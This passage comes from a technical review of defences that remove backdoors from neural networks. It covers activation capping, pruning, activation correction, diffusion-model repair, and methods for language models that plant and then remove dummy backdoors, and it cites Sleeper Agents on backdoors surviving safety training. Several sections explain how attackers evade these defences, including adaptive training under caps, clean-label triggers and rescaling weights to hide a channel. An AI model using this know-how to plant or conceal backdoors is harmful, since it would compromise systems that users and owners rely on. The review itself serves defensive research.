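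UNIT also remained effective when the attacker poisoned very little data. With a BadNets trigger on 0.1% of the training images, Fine-Pruning left an attack success rate of 99.8%, ANP left 37.3% and UNIT left 1.4%.

### Clipping or zeroing, and in which layers

A repair could set activations above the cap to zero instead of reducing them to the cap. Cheng and colleagues compared these two options, as well as capping only some of the layers, on six attacks.

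| Version | Average ASR | Reflection | DFST | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, all layers (UNIT) | 5.6% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| Set to zero, all layers | 15.2% | 23.9% | 8.6% | 39.9% |
| Clip, first two layers | 52.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Clip, last two layers | 18.6% | 8.0% | 34.8% | 57.8% |

(The paper prints 3.2% as UNIT's average here, but that is its average over all 14 attacks.)

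Zeroing can do more harm than clipping. In the example neuron above, zero is more than three deviations below the clean mean, so zeroing would replace an abnormally high activation with an abnormally low one. It also harms the model's handling of clean images whose activations exceed the cap, so UNIT probably has to set looser caps to stay within the allowance.

Capping activations in the first two layers was enough to stop BadNets and Trojan, reducing their attack success rates to 3.2% and 5.3%. Reflection needed caps in later layers, and DFST and Adap-Blend needed them throughout the network. An owner who doesn't know which attack was used should therefore cap every layer.

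### Three adaptive attacks

Cheng and colleagues designed three attacks against UNIT, all based on BadNets. When the attacker trained the model to make clean and triggered activations similar, UNIT left an ASR of at most 1.1%. When the trigger worked only on images from one class, the ASR after UNIT was between 0% and 4.4%. When the trigger had to match an exact pattern, UNIT left an ASR of about 1%.

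These results are good, but an attacker would have no reason to start from BadNets, one of the easiest backdoors for UNIT to remove. None of the three attacks directly trained the backdoor to work with caps in place. The first reduced the mean squared difference between activations, which can be small even if a few neurons still respond strongly. Attacks that other researchers had designed for different purposes caused UNIT more serious trouble.

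### Backdoors that stay under the caps

Adap-Blend, the attack by Qi, Xie and colleagues in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), makes clean and triggered images look alike inside the network. They argue that an ordinary backdoored model learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger, because the signal has to override everything else in the image. To penalise such a signal, the attacker adds the trigger to a set of training images, then keeps each image's correct label with probability $\eta$ and gives it the target label otherwise. If the trigger always determined the prediction, the model would misclassify the correctly labelled images, so it has to learn a weaker signal and combine it with the image's normal features.

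This would also make the attack less effective, so Qi and colleagues use weakened or partial triggers during training and the full trigger only in the attack. The full trigger is strong enough to outweigh the correctly labelled examples. It may also push some neurons above their caps, which could explain why UNIT reduced ASR to 15% instead of failing completely.

Two clean-label attacks caused much larger failures. *Narcissus* (2022) reports an attack that requires only examples from the target class and alters at most 0.05% of the training data, or 25 images in CIFAR-10. In COMBAT, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) alternate between training a network that generates triggers and training a stand-in for the victim's model. Cheng and colleagues compared UNIT with five newer repairs on both attacks.

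| Repair | ASR, NARCISSUS | ASR, COMBAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 88.7% |
| CLP (prunes channels that amplify changes strongly) | 84.6% | 50.9% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Feature shift tuning (Min and colleagues) | 41.5% | 73.8% |
| FT-SAM (modified fine-tuning) | 43.6% | 62.4% |
| Super-FT (fine-tuning with a special learning-rate schedule) | 59.5% | 59.3% |
| UNIT | 38.0% | 48.6% |

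UNIT did best against both attacks, but they still worked on 38% and 49% of images, which is a serious threat. Clean accuracy also fell by almost 4 points in each case, about twice the allowed drop. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these attacks produce only very subtle differences between clean and triggered activations.

Capping activations may not stop clean-label attacks, in which the trigger appears during training only on images that really belong to the target class. If that class is "frog", the model can learn the trigger as one more sign of a frog. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of a car, it may activate the same neurons as a real frog does, to about the same degree. The clean sample contains frogs, so the caps have to allow those activations.

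A trigger can also spread its effect over many neurons. In the earlier example, one neuron rose from 1.0 to 6.0 and gave the next neuron an extra input of 2.5. Suppose that 25 such neurons each rise by just 0.2:

$$25 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 2.5.$$

The effect is the same, but each activation is now 1.2, less than one deviation above its mean. A cap low enough to prevent this would cut the activations of about a quarter of clean images. Capping each neuron separately also does little to limit their combined effect. With the caps at 2.2, the 25 neurons could together add up to $25 \times 0.5 \times 1.2 = 15$ to the input, six times what the single neuron added without a cap.

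Results for other activation functions fit this explanation. On BadNets models, UNIT reduced the ASR to between 0.8% and 1.6% with six functions that have no upper limit, but only to 5.3% with sigmoid and 6.0% with tanh, whose outputs never exceed 1. A trigger can't push sigmoid or tanh neurons far above their clean range, so the backdoor probably depends more on combinations of ordinary values.

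A trigger might also work by lowering activations, for example by silencing the neurons that identify a stop sign, and an upper limit cannot prevent that. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses both upper and lower limits, but applies them to the inputs of neurons in spiking networks, a different kind of network whose neurons communicate in pulses.

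## Other ways to set the caps or correct the activations

UNIT tightens its caps by penalising their total size, but a trigger that raises many neurons' activations slightly can keep them all below the caps. Other methods choose the caps by their effect on the network's output, or move abnormal activations back towards normal instead of capping them.

### Caps that limit the network's confidence

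Before UNIT, *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced MMBM, which learns an upper bound on each neuron's activation from a few clean images, without changing the weights. Like UNIT, MMBM penalises large activations directly. It was the runner-up in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition.

The same paper also observed that the strong signal a backdoored network learns for its trigger can make it abnormally confident in the target class, but MMBM did not use this observation. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) used it to develop a repair called MMAC, which chooses caps that keep the largest possible margins small. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

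Let $f_y(x)$ be the original network's logit for class $y$, and $\hat f_y(x)$ the capped network's. With $n$ clean images, $K$ classes and $J$ artificial images $x_{jy}$ per class, MMAC minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{x}\sum_{y}\big(\hat f_y(x)-f_y(x)\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{JK}\sum_{y}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\hat f_y(x_{jy})-\max_{k\neq y}\hat f_k(x_{jy})\Big).$$

The first part keeps the logits on clean images close to their original values. The second adds up the margins on artificial images, which MMAC constructs to make those margins as large as possible. It alternates between the images and the caps:

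1. For each class, start from random pixels and adjust them until the capped network's margin for that class stops growing.
2. Adjust the caps to lower $L$ for a number of rounds, using these images.
3. After each round, raise $\lambda$ if the capped network's accuracy on the clean sample is above a threshold such as 95%, and lower it otherwise.
4. Construct new images, since the old ones may no longer give the largest margins.

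A margin depends on all neurons together, so in principle MMAC can respond to a trigger that slightly raises many neurons' activations, but it still sets only one cap per feature map. It also checks accuracy on the same images it uses to set the caps, whereas UNIT holds some images back for this check.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of caps on CIFAR-10, along with MMDF, an extension of MMAC described below. The table shows average attack success rates (ASR) and includes I-BAU, the best of the older repairs they ran.

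| Attack | No repair | I-BAU | MMBM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3% | 3.2% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| BadNets | 99.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Warp | 96.3% | 4.6% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Input-aware | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Clean Label | 94.1% | 35.6% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The paper lists 50 clean images for the three capping methods and 100 for I-BAU. These are probably counts per class, because the corresponding number for a dataset with 200 classes is 5.

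The chessboard trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, with an intensity of 3 out of 255. It raises activations only slightly above their clean levels, and MMBM hardly affects it. MMAC does much better on average, but the standard deviation is 36.5 points, so it works on some models and fails on others. Among the other attacks, MMAC is clearly better than MMBM only on the warp. MMAC takes about 274 seconds per model, compared with 25 for MMBM, mostly because it keeps constructing new images.

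Wang and colleagues add lower limits for networks whose activations can also be strongly negative. They tested MMAC with both upper and lower limits on a BadNets model that uses LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets some negative signal through, and the ASR afterwards was 4.8%.

### Comparing the capped network with the original

MMDF keeps both networks and runs every input through each. It measures how much the caps reduce the margin of the class that the original network chose:

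$$S = \text{margin in the original network} - \text{margin in the capped network}.$$

The owner fits a normal distribution to the values of $S$ on the clean sample. The owner then treats an input as triggered if its $S$ falls in the top 0.5% of that distribution.

Suppose the original network gives a stop sign with the yellow square a logit of 14 for "speed limit" and 5 for "stop", and the capped network gives 6 and 5. Both networks answer "speed limit", so the caps alone have failed. The margin has fallen from 9 to 1, so $S$ is 8. If $S$ on clean images averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, this is far outside the normal range. MMDF then uses the capped network's best answer other than "speed limit", which is "stop".

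MMDF rules out the original answer for every flagged input, so a triggered image gets the attacker's label only if the detector misses it. This explains the very low ASR on the chessboard images. But MMDF classified only 67.4% of those images correctly, while I-BAU had a higher ASR and classified 84.6% correctly.

The same rule means that if MMDF flags a clean image the original network classified correctly, the final answer must be wrong. Clean accuracy on the chessboard models fell from 91.3% to 89.1%. Unflagged images keep their original answers, so MMDF must have flagged at least 2.1% of clean images, about four times the intended rate. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean sample gives an inaccurate bell curve.

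They also tested an attack that UNIT's developers had not tried, which trains the backdoor with caps in place. The attacker repeatedly estimates the caps, then trains the capped network on clean and triggered images while penalising activations on triggered images that exceed the caps. A larger $\beta$ makes this penalty stronger.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy before repair | ASR after MMAC | ASR after MMDF |
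|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 53.1% | 2.3% |

An attacker can therefore train a backdoor to work under caps, although this lowers the model's clean accuracy, which might make a buyer suspicious. MMDF resisted the attack much better, but the attacker's loss did not penalise $S$ itself, and an attack that did so would be a harder test. The trigger was also a BadNets patch, which caps normally handle well.

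### Limits that act on the weights

Channel-Lipschitz pruning needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the idea that a channel which detects a small trigger must react strongly to small changes in the input. The Lipschitz constant of a channel $F_k$ is the smallest number $C_k$ for which

$$\|F_k(x)-F_k(x')\| \le C_k\,\|x-x'\|$$

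holds for every pair of inputs. Computing it exactly is hard, but the weights give an upper bound. Multiply the largest factors by which each earlier layer can stretch a signal, then multiply by the factor for the channel itself. The earlier layers contribute the same amount to every channel in a layer, so only the last factor matters for comparing them. The method deletes each channel whose factor is more than $u$ standard deviations above its layer's mean.

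In a BadNets model, most channels that reacted exceptionally strongly to the trigger also had abnormally high bounds. But the bound describes the worst possible input change, which need not resemble the trigger, and clean-label attacks seem to raise the bounds less. In UNIT's tests, two such attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT, still worked more than half the time after this kind of pruning. An attacker can also disguise a channel in a ReLU network by halving its incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights. This halves the channel's bound without changing the network's outputs, though it may raise bounds in the next layer.

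Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, argue that weights alone are a poor guide to backdoor behaviour. They use ten clean images to measure three more signs of a suspicious channel: a weak response to clean images, little correlation with other channels in its layer, and a large effect on the loss. Pruning by the combined score reduced ASR by more than 50% on four attacks, but lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 7%. The method needs very few images, but that is a large loss of accuracy for a repair that may leave a usable backdoor.

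*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* limits the neurons' inputs rather than their activations, because a spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1 and its internal charge already has fixed limits. Since a pulse always has the value 1, the paper treats limiting the inputs as equivalent to limiting the connection weights. Its loss shrinks the range between the limits while keeping the average charge in the last layer close to normal on clean recordings.

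The researchers tested this on recordings of hand gestures with three triggers: a fixed patch, a moving patch and a pattern generated for each recording. Before repair, the attack success rate was 100% for all three.

| Version | ASR, fixed | ASR, moving | ASR, generated | Clean accuracy, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit only | 85.8% | 75.8% | 19.4% | 84.4% |
| Upper and lower limits | 30.4% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 72.2% |
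| Both limits, suspected target class only | 19.9% | 38.1% | 2.8% | 96.3% |

The lower limit makes a large difference, but it reduces the accuracy of the fixed-patch models from 98.1% to 72.2%. The last version avoids most of this loss by first guessing the target class and then using the limited network only when the original network predicts that class. About two-thirds of the test recordings served as the clean sample, so these figures rest on few recordings and vary widely between models.

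### Moving the activations back

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) try to undo the trigger's whole effect on the activations instead of cutting off the excess. They observe that a trigger pushes a layer's activations in a similar direction on different images. If the owner could shift the activations back, the network should again recognise what is in the image.

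They prove this for a simple case with two classes. Clean inputs form a bell-shaped cloud around $-\mu$ for one class and $\mu$ for the other, and the trigger moves inputs from the first class by $\epsilon$. The network has one hidden layer without a non-linear function. Its batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean $m_j$ from each neuron's input $w_j\cdot x$ and rescales the result. If the trigger doesn't change the spread of the inputs, adding $w_j\cdot\epsilon$ to the stored mean cancels it exactly. A partial correction uses

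$$m_j(\alpha) = m_j + (1-\alpha)\,w_j\cdot\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the trigger's shift that remains. The theorem states that the chance of classifying a triggered input correctly falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. It requires that the network is right more than half the time on each class, that the attack works more than half the time and that triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones.

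For example, suppose the true-class logit minus the target-class logit is normally distributed on clean inputs, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the trigger lowers this difference by 5. If a correction leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of that shift, the mean becomes $2-5\alpha$. The model answers correctly when the difference is positive, which happens for 0.1% of triggered inputs with no correction, 31% with half the shift removed, 84% with 80% removed, and 98% with all of it removed, the same as for clean inputs.

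A deep network is not linear, and matching each neuron's distribution separately does not guarantee that the neurons also combine normally. The theorem therefore supports the method without ensuring that it works. In its general form, the correction for one activation $z$ is

$$h(z)=\max\left(\min\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},\,\omega\right),\,\nu\right).$$

Here $\mu$ now stands for the shift, $\sigma$ for the scale, $\omega$ for the upper limit and $\nu$ for the lower limit. In their experiments, Li and colleagues adjusted only the means and standard deviations in existing batch-normalisation layers. ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of these, compared with about 11 million weights.

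The owner needs triggered activations to compare with the clean ones, but these are hard to get without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues use a detector that reconstructs a likely trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. They add this trigger to clean images, then adjust the correction until the activations with and without the trigger have similar distributions. If the detector finds no backdoor, the method does nothing, and if the estimated trigger is wrong, the correction may be wrong too.

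The corrected network handles only inputs that the original network assigns to the suspected target class. If their predictions differ, the corrected network's prediction replaces the original one. On the BadNets models, this method also flagged 14% of clean images from the target class as triggered.

With 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced ASR to between 0.3% and 2.3% across six trigger types, each with one target class or many. Accuracy on triggered inputs was between 84% and 89%, higher than with any of the six other repairs in every case. The method worked less well on triggers that cover the whole image more strongly. For a blended picture, ASR was 12.8% and accuracy on triggered inputs was 62.5%. For the wave pattern, ASR fell to 1.6%, but the network classified only 33.6% of the triggered images correctly.

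### The same shift in image generators

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. If the model is backdoored, adding a trigger such as a white square to the starting noise makes it produce a picture the attacker chose. These models don't output classes, so most repairs for classifiers don't apply. An, Chou and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Elijah* that the known attacks all work by shifting the noise distribution and preserving that shift from step to step.

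This gives the owner a way to search for the trigger. Let $M(\epsilon)$ be the noise that the model predicts at the first step from starting noise $\epsilon$. For a clean model the predictions average out to about zero, whereas a trigger $\tau$ should move the average by some multiple of $\tau$. Elijah therefore looks for the $\tau$ that minimises

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[M(\epsilon+\tau)]-\gamma\tau\big\|,$$

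with $\gamma = 0.5$ for one common type of diffusion model. To remove the backdoor, the owner makes a frozen copy $M_f$ of the suspect model and trains the original with

$$L = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|M(\epsilon+\tau)-M_f(\epsilon)\| + \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|M(\epsilon)-M_f(\epsilon)\| + L_{\text{diffusion}}.$$

The first part teaches the model to treat noise with the trigger like noise without it. The second preserves the model's normal behaviour. Without the frozen copy as a reference, training could move the clean outputs towards the backdoor instead. These two parts disable the real trigger within 20 updates, but An and colleagues then searched again and found a different trigger that still produced the attacker's picture. They therefore added $L_{\text{diffusion}}$, the ordinary training loss on clean images. These images can be 10% of the real training data or pictures the backdoored model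 generates, and both worked equally well in their test.

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks. It detected nearly all the backdoors. Repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 99% on average, and by 96% for the hardest type of model. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real images worsened by 3% on average and by 17% in the worst groups. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data left ASR near 100%.

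The three attacks were the only published ones of this kind at the time, and all rely on the shift that Elijah searches for. An and colleagues also tried adding the removal loss to an attack, but the model then failed to learn the backdoor. A backdoor that doesn't preserve a simple shift would be a more informative test of Elijah.

### Correcting one input at a time

*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIRE, which also subtracts the trigger's effect, but does so while the model is in use. FIRE learns from inputs that a separate detector has already flagged as triggered, and doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger.

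For a given layer, let $\bar a_{\text{trig}}$ be the average activations of the flagged images so far and $\bar a_{\text{clean}}$ the average over a small clean sample. FIRE also blurs the flagged images and changes their colours, which should damage the trigger more than the main content, and records the average $\bar a_{\text{blur}}$. Its estimate of the trigger's direction is

$$b = \tfrac12\big(\bar a_{\text{trig}}-\bar a_{\text{clean}}\big)+\tfrac12\big(\bar a_{\text{trig}}-\bar a_{\text{blur}}\big).$$

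FIRE subtracts $b$ from the current image's activations and runs the rest of the network. It tries the layers in order and returns the first answer that differs from the original.

In a preliminary experiment with known triggers, Ahlers and colleagues estimated the direction from 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger, for seven attacks and three combinations of network and dataset. Subtracting it at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered inputs within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 cases. The best layer depended on the attack. For the warp on CIFAR-10, correcting the first layer they tried gave 13% accuracy and correcting the third gave 90%, while an input-aware trigger required correcting the last.

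When the trigger is unknown, FIRE does much worse at first. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, it correctly classified 22% of images when they were the first flagged input and 73% when they were the tenth. With only one flagged image, the average is that image, so subtracting $b$ also removes much of what distinguishes it from an average picture. As more images are flagged, their differences cancel out in the average.

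Ahlers and colleagues motivate FIRE with a self-driving car that must read a tampered sign immediately, but FIRE performs worst on the first image. ShrinkPad, an older method that shrinks the image and pads its edges, averaged 59% in the same tests from the first image on. FIRE with ShrinkPad instead of blurring matched ShrinkPad alone on the first image and improved with further images for six of the seven attacks, so it seems the more practical choice for a car.

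FIRE takes 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.4 seconds for a method that cleans the image with a diffusion model. It also works despite some detector errors. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell from 73% to 69%. Accuracy on the clean images may fall more, because FIRE changes the model's original answer, which was probably right.

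| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBM | Caps each neuron | Small clean sample | Faint triggers over the whole image |
| MMAC | Caps activations to limit margins | Small clean sample, more computing time | Chessboard trigger on some models |
| MMDF | Replaces answers for flagged inputs | Small clean sample, two networks in use | Turns false alarms into errors |
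| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | Deletes channels | Weights only | Some clean-label attacks |
| Spiking-network limits | Limits neuron inputs on both sides | Unlabelled clean recordings | Fixed and moving patches |
| Li and colleagues | Shifts and rescales activations | Clean images, reconstructed trigger | Correct answers under strong whole-image triggers |
| Elijah | Retrains the weights | Reconstructed trigger, real or generated images | Untested on backdoors without a simple shift |
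| FIRE | Subtracts a direction from activations | Detector, clean sample, several triggered inputs | The first triggered inputs |

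## Removing unknown triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse can test each class in an image classifier's fixed list as the attacker's possible target, but a language model that writes text has no such list. The attacker may want the model to insult the user, refuse harmless requests, answer dangerous ones or insert malicious code. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) calls the possible goals essentially unbounded. The trigger can also vary, from a word or random string to a sentence structure or a writing style such as Shakespeare's.

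Cloning is also much harder for language models. MEDIC trains a network from random weights on a few thousand images, but a language model learns most of its abilities by pretraining on a huge amount of text, and cloning one would mean repeating much of that pretraining. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists heavy training requirements as a drawback of repairs that need a clean reference model, though W2SDefense reduces them by using a small one. Most repairs for language models therefore continue training the suspect model, often with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

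Further training alone may not remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed that planted behaviour, such as writing exploitable code, could survive standard safety training, including fine-tuning and adversarial training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned examples however large the model is, which makes the threat look more practical.

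Some newer repairs do work on backdoors modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) tested their method on a backdoor that made a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters refuse requests. The attack success rate (ASR) was 92.7% before repair, 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0% after their method. This backdoor came from brief fine-tuning with 500 poisoned examples, so the *Sleeper Agents* models might still be harder to repair.

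### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Several recent methods attack the unknown backdoor indirectly. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which can weaken the unknown one too. Iwahana and colleagues mainly tested this on jailbreak backdoors, which make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. For a model that someone has downloaded, the steps are:

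1. Choose a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic".
2. Insert it into 200 harmful requests and pair each with a harmful answer. Fine-tune the model on these, together with 200 harmful requests that lack the word and are paired with refusals.
3. Fine-tune the model again on 200 harmful requests that contain the word, this time paired with refusals.

Both rounds together take less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the results on Llama-3.1-8B for three triggers that the defender did not know. Helpfulness is the average score, from 0 to 10, that another language model gave the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of general questions.

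| Repair | ASR, random string | ASR, Shakespearean style | ASR, sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 5.1 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 3.6 |
| Planting and removing | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.4 |

(BEEAR looks for changes to the model's internal signals that produce harmful answers, then trains the model to stay safe despite them.)

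On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, planting and removing left an attack success rate of at most 3%. Helpfulness hardly changed on Qwen but fell from 4.6 to 4.1 on Mistral.

ASR here is only the share of answers that contained no typical refusal phrase. A test on school mathematics is better evidence that the model works normally again, because it measured correct answers. In this test, the attacker's trigger made the models answer wrongly, and the defender planted the known backdoor while training on the poisoned data. Removing the known backdoor raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the attacker's trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% on problems without a trigger. Mistral's accuracy with the attacker's trigger rose from 0.5% to 46.0%, but its accuracy without a trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

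It is less clear how much the planting contributes. Fine-tuning on refusals worked much worse, but its training requests contained no odd words. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the third step without the second, which would show whether teaching the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" is enough. That training alone might help, because in the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already had an ASR of 33% before the defender planted anything, compared with 5% for requests with no trigger. The attacker's backdoor apparently responded to odd strings in general.

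Lin and colleagues had earlier used two known triggers. In their main example, the attacker's unknown trigger made a model begin its answers with "Aha", and the defender's two known triggers made it reply "What can I say". An extra loss pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two known triggers together. They found that activations for the unknown trigger moved to the same region. They attribute this to overwriting, in which the attacker's trigger starts to produce the defender's reply. The defender then trains the model to give correct answers when the known triggers are present.

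In tests on three models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, this reduced the average attack success rate from over 94% to between 2.9% and 5.9%, without lowering average accuracy. The defender did not need to know the attacker's goal. But the task was narrow and had short answers, so one fixed reply may easily overwrite another.

### Why removing one backdoor can weaken another

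Iwahana and colleagues suggest that backdoors with the same goal share internal mechanisms. A jailbreak trigger of any form has to switch the model from refusing to answering. To test this, they measured how a trigger $t$ shifts the activations $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t)-h_\ell(x)\big).$$

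They then compared the shifts for pairs of triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two shifts point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. The models had learned both backdoors in the same round of training, which may have made the shifts more alike.

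Similar answers could also produce similar activations. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues used GCG, an attack that needs no backdoor and gets harmful answers by adding a computed string to the prompt. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors' activations still resembled each other more than either resembled GCG's. These few examples support a shared mechanism between the backdoors.

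Bouger and colleagues studied a wider range of goals. They worked with six models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, each with up to 8 billion parameters. They used eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three rare words:

- Two switch the output to French or German.
- Two make the text describe something positive or negative.
- Two produce the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
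- Two switch to capital or lower-case letters.

The researchers planted all eight backdoors in Qwen and Llama through 50 steps of further pretraining, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on ordinary web text, where 1% of the examples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the text's normal continuation. They trained a control model on the same kind of text without triggers.

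On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The control model kept all its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every family, usually surviving the removal of others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that they may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

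Gaperon most closely resembles a suspect model that an owner might need to clean, because its French and German backdoors date from its original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the newer lower-case backdoor also weakened the two older ones. This suggests that a defender can weaken an old backdoor by planting and removing a new one, though the researchers chose all the backdoors themselves.

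### Measuring how similar two removals are

To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). For each component $\ell$ of the model, such as an attention head, they measure how far a removal changes the activation on text with a given trigger. If $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change from removal $i$, then

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_\ell \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

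Suppose that, on text with the French trigger, directly removing the French backdoor changes three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. On the same text, removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and removing "BOB" changes them by 0, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance from the French removal is $0.1+0+0.1=0.2$ for the German removal and $0.5+0.2+0.2=0.9$ for the "BOB" removal, so the German removal is more likely to suppress the French backdoor.

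The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate (ASR) ranged from about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model. ASR usually stayed high until CASD fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

Some correlation is to be expected, because a removal that stops the French trigger from working has to change how the model processes that trigger. CASD also compares only the size of the changes, so two removals could change a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. An owner cannot use CASD to choose which backdoor to plant, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger, which the owner doesn't.

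Another possible explanation is that the models learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues tested this on one pair of backdoors with different kinds of trigger, replacing the rare words of the "positive" backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This test leaves the question open, partly because the pair had not shown the strongest transfer with its original triggers.

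Removing the backdoors reduced general ability only slightly. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 70.0% before removal and between 69.5% and 69.8% after it. Planting the backdoors had already lowered accuracy from 74.7%, which Bouger and colleagues attribute to further pretraining on web text. A defender who planted backdoors in the same way would have to accept a similar loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop from planting was only about one point.

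### When only the defender's backdoor disappears

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal, but they also tested a case where the defender does not. The attacker's backdoor was a jailbreak, while the defender's backdoor made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid".

| Model | Attacker's ASR before removal | Attacker's ASR after removal | Defender's ASR after removal |
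|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% | 0.5% |

The defender's backdoor almost disappeared, but the attacker's still worked about half the time or more. An owner who didn't know the attacker's trigger would see only that the defender's backdoor was almost gone. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different goals and removing them together, but they have not tried it.

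Planting a second trigger and then removing it may not remove the attacker's backdoor, even if the two triggers are meant to have similar effects. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested this approach on a retriever, the model that finds documents for a language model to read. The attacker had trained it to return one particular document whenever a question contained the word "author". The researchers adapted BPO, a repair designed for image models. In one version, the defender also trained the retriever to return a single document in response to a trigger, then trained it to return the correct documents again.

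On a sample of training examples, the defender's document came first for 100% of the triggered questions after planting and for 0% after removal, but the attacker's backdoor survived. The table shows F1 scores, which measure the overlap in words between the final answers and the correct ones, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents.

| Retriever | F1 without the attacker's trigger | F1 with it |
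|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 57.0% | 28.1% |
| Defender's trigger returns one document | 56.0% | 26.0% |
| Defender's triggers return various wrong documents | 53.6% | 27.5% |

Neither version helped, and training longer in the removal stage brought no consistent improvement. The result shows that a defender can completely remove a planted backdoor and leave the original backdoor working, even when the two have similar goals. It does not refute the language-model methods, because Xu and colleagues leave a version suited to retrievers for future work. An attacker could also try to make a backdoor survive removal by designing it to shift activations in an unusual direction. Iwahana and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

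### CROW: smoother changes from layer to layer

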